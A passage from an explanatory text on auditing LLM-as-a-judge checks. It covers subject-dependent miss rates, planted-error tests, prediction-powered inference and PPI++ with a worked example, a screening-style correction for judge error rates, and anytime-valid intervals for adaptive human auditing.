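A miss rate measured on one subject may not hold on another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One measure of a judge's usefulness is the share of right answers it accepts minus its miss rate. This difference is zero for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. When Mistral Large judged Gemma's answers, the difference was 40 percentage points in mathematics but only 9 in biology, where the interval included zero. For Qwen's biology answers it was 38 points, so the difference also depended on which model was being judged.

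An audit should sample each important subject separately, including some not used to build the check. The average over all subjects could look good even if the check is useless in one of them.

A builder can test a check by planting errors in right answers, such as a changed dose, date or step of reasoning, and counting how many of the altered answers the check accepts. This takes little work because the builder already knows where the errors are. If the check misses planted errors, that is a clear warning, but a check that catches them all can still miss the model's own errors. The repeat-and-compare check in the thousand-answer example accepts every stable error, yet it would catch every error planted in a right answer, because the model would keep giving the right answer and the altered one would disagree with it.

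Stable errors from earlier audits are a harder test of the check. If a builder adjusts the check until it catches them, the next test needs new errors, because the old ones no longer show how the check handles errors it wasn't adjusted to catch.

Updates include new versions of the model and changes to the prompt, the threshold, the verifier and the kind of questions users ask. Reference answers can be reused in the next audit if they are still correct, but a "wrong" label applies to only one answer, and the new model may give a different one. In the thousand-answer example, the model's improvement lowered the risk by only 2 points. An audit of 200 accepted answers has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so it couldn't reliably detect that change. Detecting the doubled miss rate would also require a fresh sample of rejected answers.

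### Prediction-powered inference

Outside labels are expensive and model verdicts are cheap, so builders would like to use verdicts to narrow the interval. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without assuming that the verdicts are right. Their method uses a large set of N answers with only model verdicts and a small set of n answers with both verdicts and outside labels. Let f be 1 if the model calls an answer wrong and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the outside label says it is wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate is

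(average of f over the N answers) − (average of f − y over the n answers)

The first term is what the model's verdicts suggest. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, measures how far off those verdicts are on average. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

Suppose a second model judges the 200 accepted answers that reviewers labelled:

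| | Second model says wrong | Second model says right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers say wrong | 15 | 10 |
| Reviewers say right | 1 | 174 |

The second model calls 16 answers wrong, or 8%, while the reviewers found 25, or 12.5%. The rectifier is therefore 8% − 12.5% = −4.5%. The second model also judges 10,000 accepted answers without labels and calls 900 of them wrong, or 9%. The estimate is

9% − (−4.5%) = 13.5%

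with a margin of 3.2 points. The labels alone gave a margin of 4.6 points, and it would take about 400 of them to reach 3.2.

The method works with a biased model because the bias cancels. Suppose the model would call a fraction a of all such answers wrong, and the true fraction is θ. The first term then averages a and the second averages a − θ, so their difference is θ whatever a is. Errors that both models share also count in full, because each of the 10 wrong answers that the second model accepted increases the correction.

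The guarantee holds only if the labelled answers are a random sample from the same source as the others, the second model has not learned from their labels, and the labels are correct. If a language model supplied the labels, the correction would remove only the difference between the two models, and any error they shared would remain in the estimate.

Poor verdicts can make the estimate less precise, though they don't bias it. A second model that flipped a coin for each answer would widen the margin in the example to 8.4 points, well above the margin from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying every verdict by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 uses only the labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely verdicts and labels vary together. Builders have to estimate it from the data, which adds some uncertainty when there are few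 labels.

With a well-chosen λ and many unlabelled answers, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the verdicts and the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows this for comparisons of translation systems. In the example above, the squared correlation is 0.52, so the verdicts save about half the labels. A self-check's accept-or-reject verdict would save none here, because it is the same for every accepted answer. The self-check's confidence score could still help if wrong answers tended to score lower.

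### Correcting a judge's error rates

An older correction, from medical screening, starts from the judge's error rates. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, it estimates a model's accuracy as

(share of answers accepted − miss rate) / (share of right answers accepted − miss rate)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones, and 60% of answers overall, the model's estimated accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. With these error rates, the judge's acceptance rate overstates the model's accuracy when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%.

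Lee and colleagues prefer this correction because it stays valid when the proportion of errors differs between the new and labelled answers, whereas prediction-powered estimates can become biased. But this advantage depends on the judge's two acceptance rates staying the same, and Fiedler's experiments show that they may not. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With one set of error rates for both models, the correction put Qwen ahead by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither interval contained the true difference. *PPI++*, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points. Neither method compensates for a judge that can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

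Choi and colleagues tested how often this older correction would save human labels compared with labelling a random sample directly, using 56 pairings of a model and a judge on each of two benchmarks. Even under favourable assumptions, it saved labels for only 6 pairings on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5's answers, yet the correction would have needed about four times as many human labels as direct sampling. A judge that accepts nearly every answer can be right most of the time about a strong model while providing little information about its errors.

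An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but not if a builder recalculates it after every label and stops when it looks good. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) construct intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. Their method uses model verdicts to set the probability that each item goes to a human, and never lets that probability fall to zero. It weights each human label by the inverse of the probability, so a label on an item with a 5% chance of review counts 20 times. On a set of human preferences between chatbots, the method needed about 870 labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. The interval stays valid even if the model judges are biased, badly calibrated or prone to the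 same errors, because its validity comes from the random choice of which items people label.
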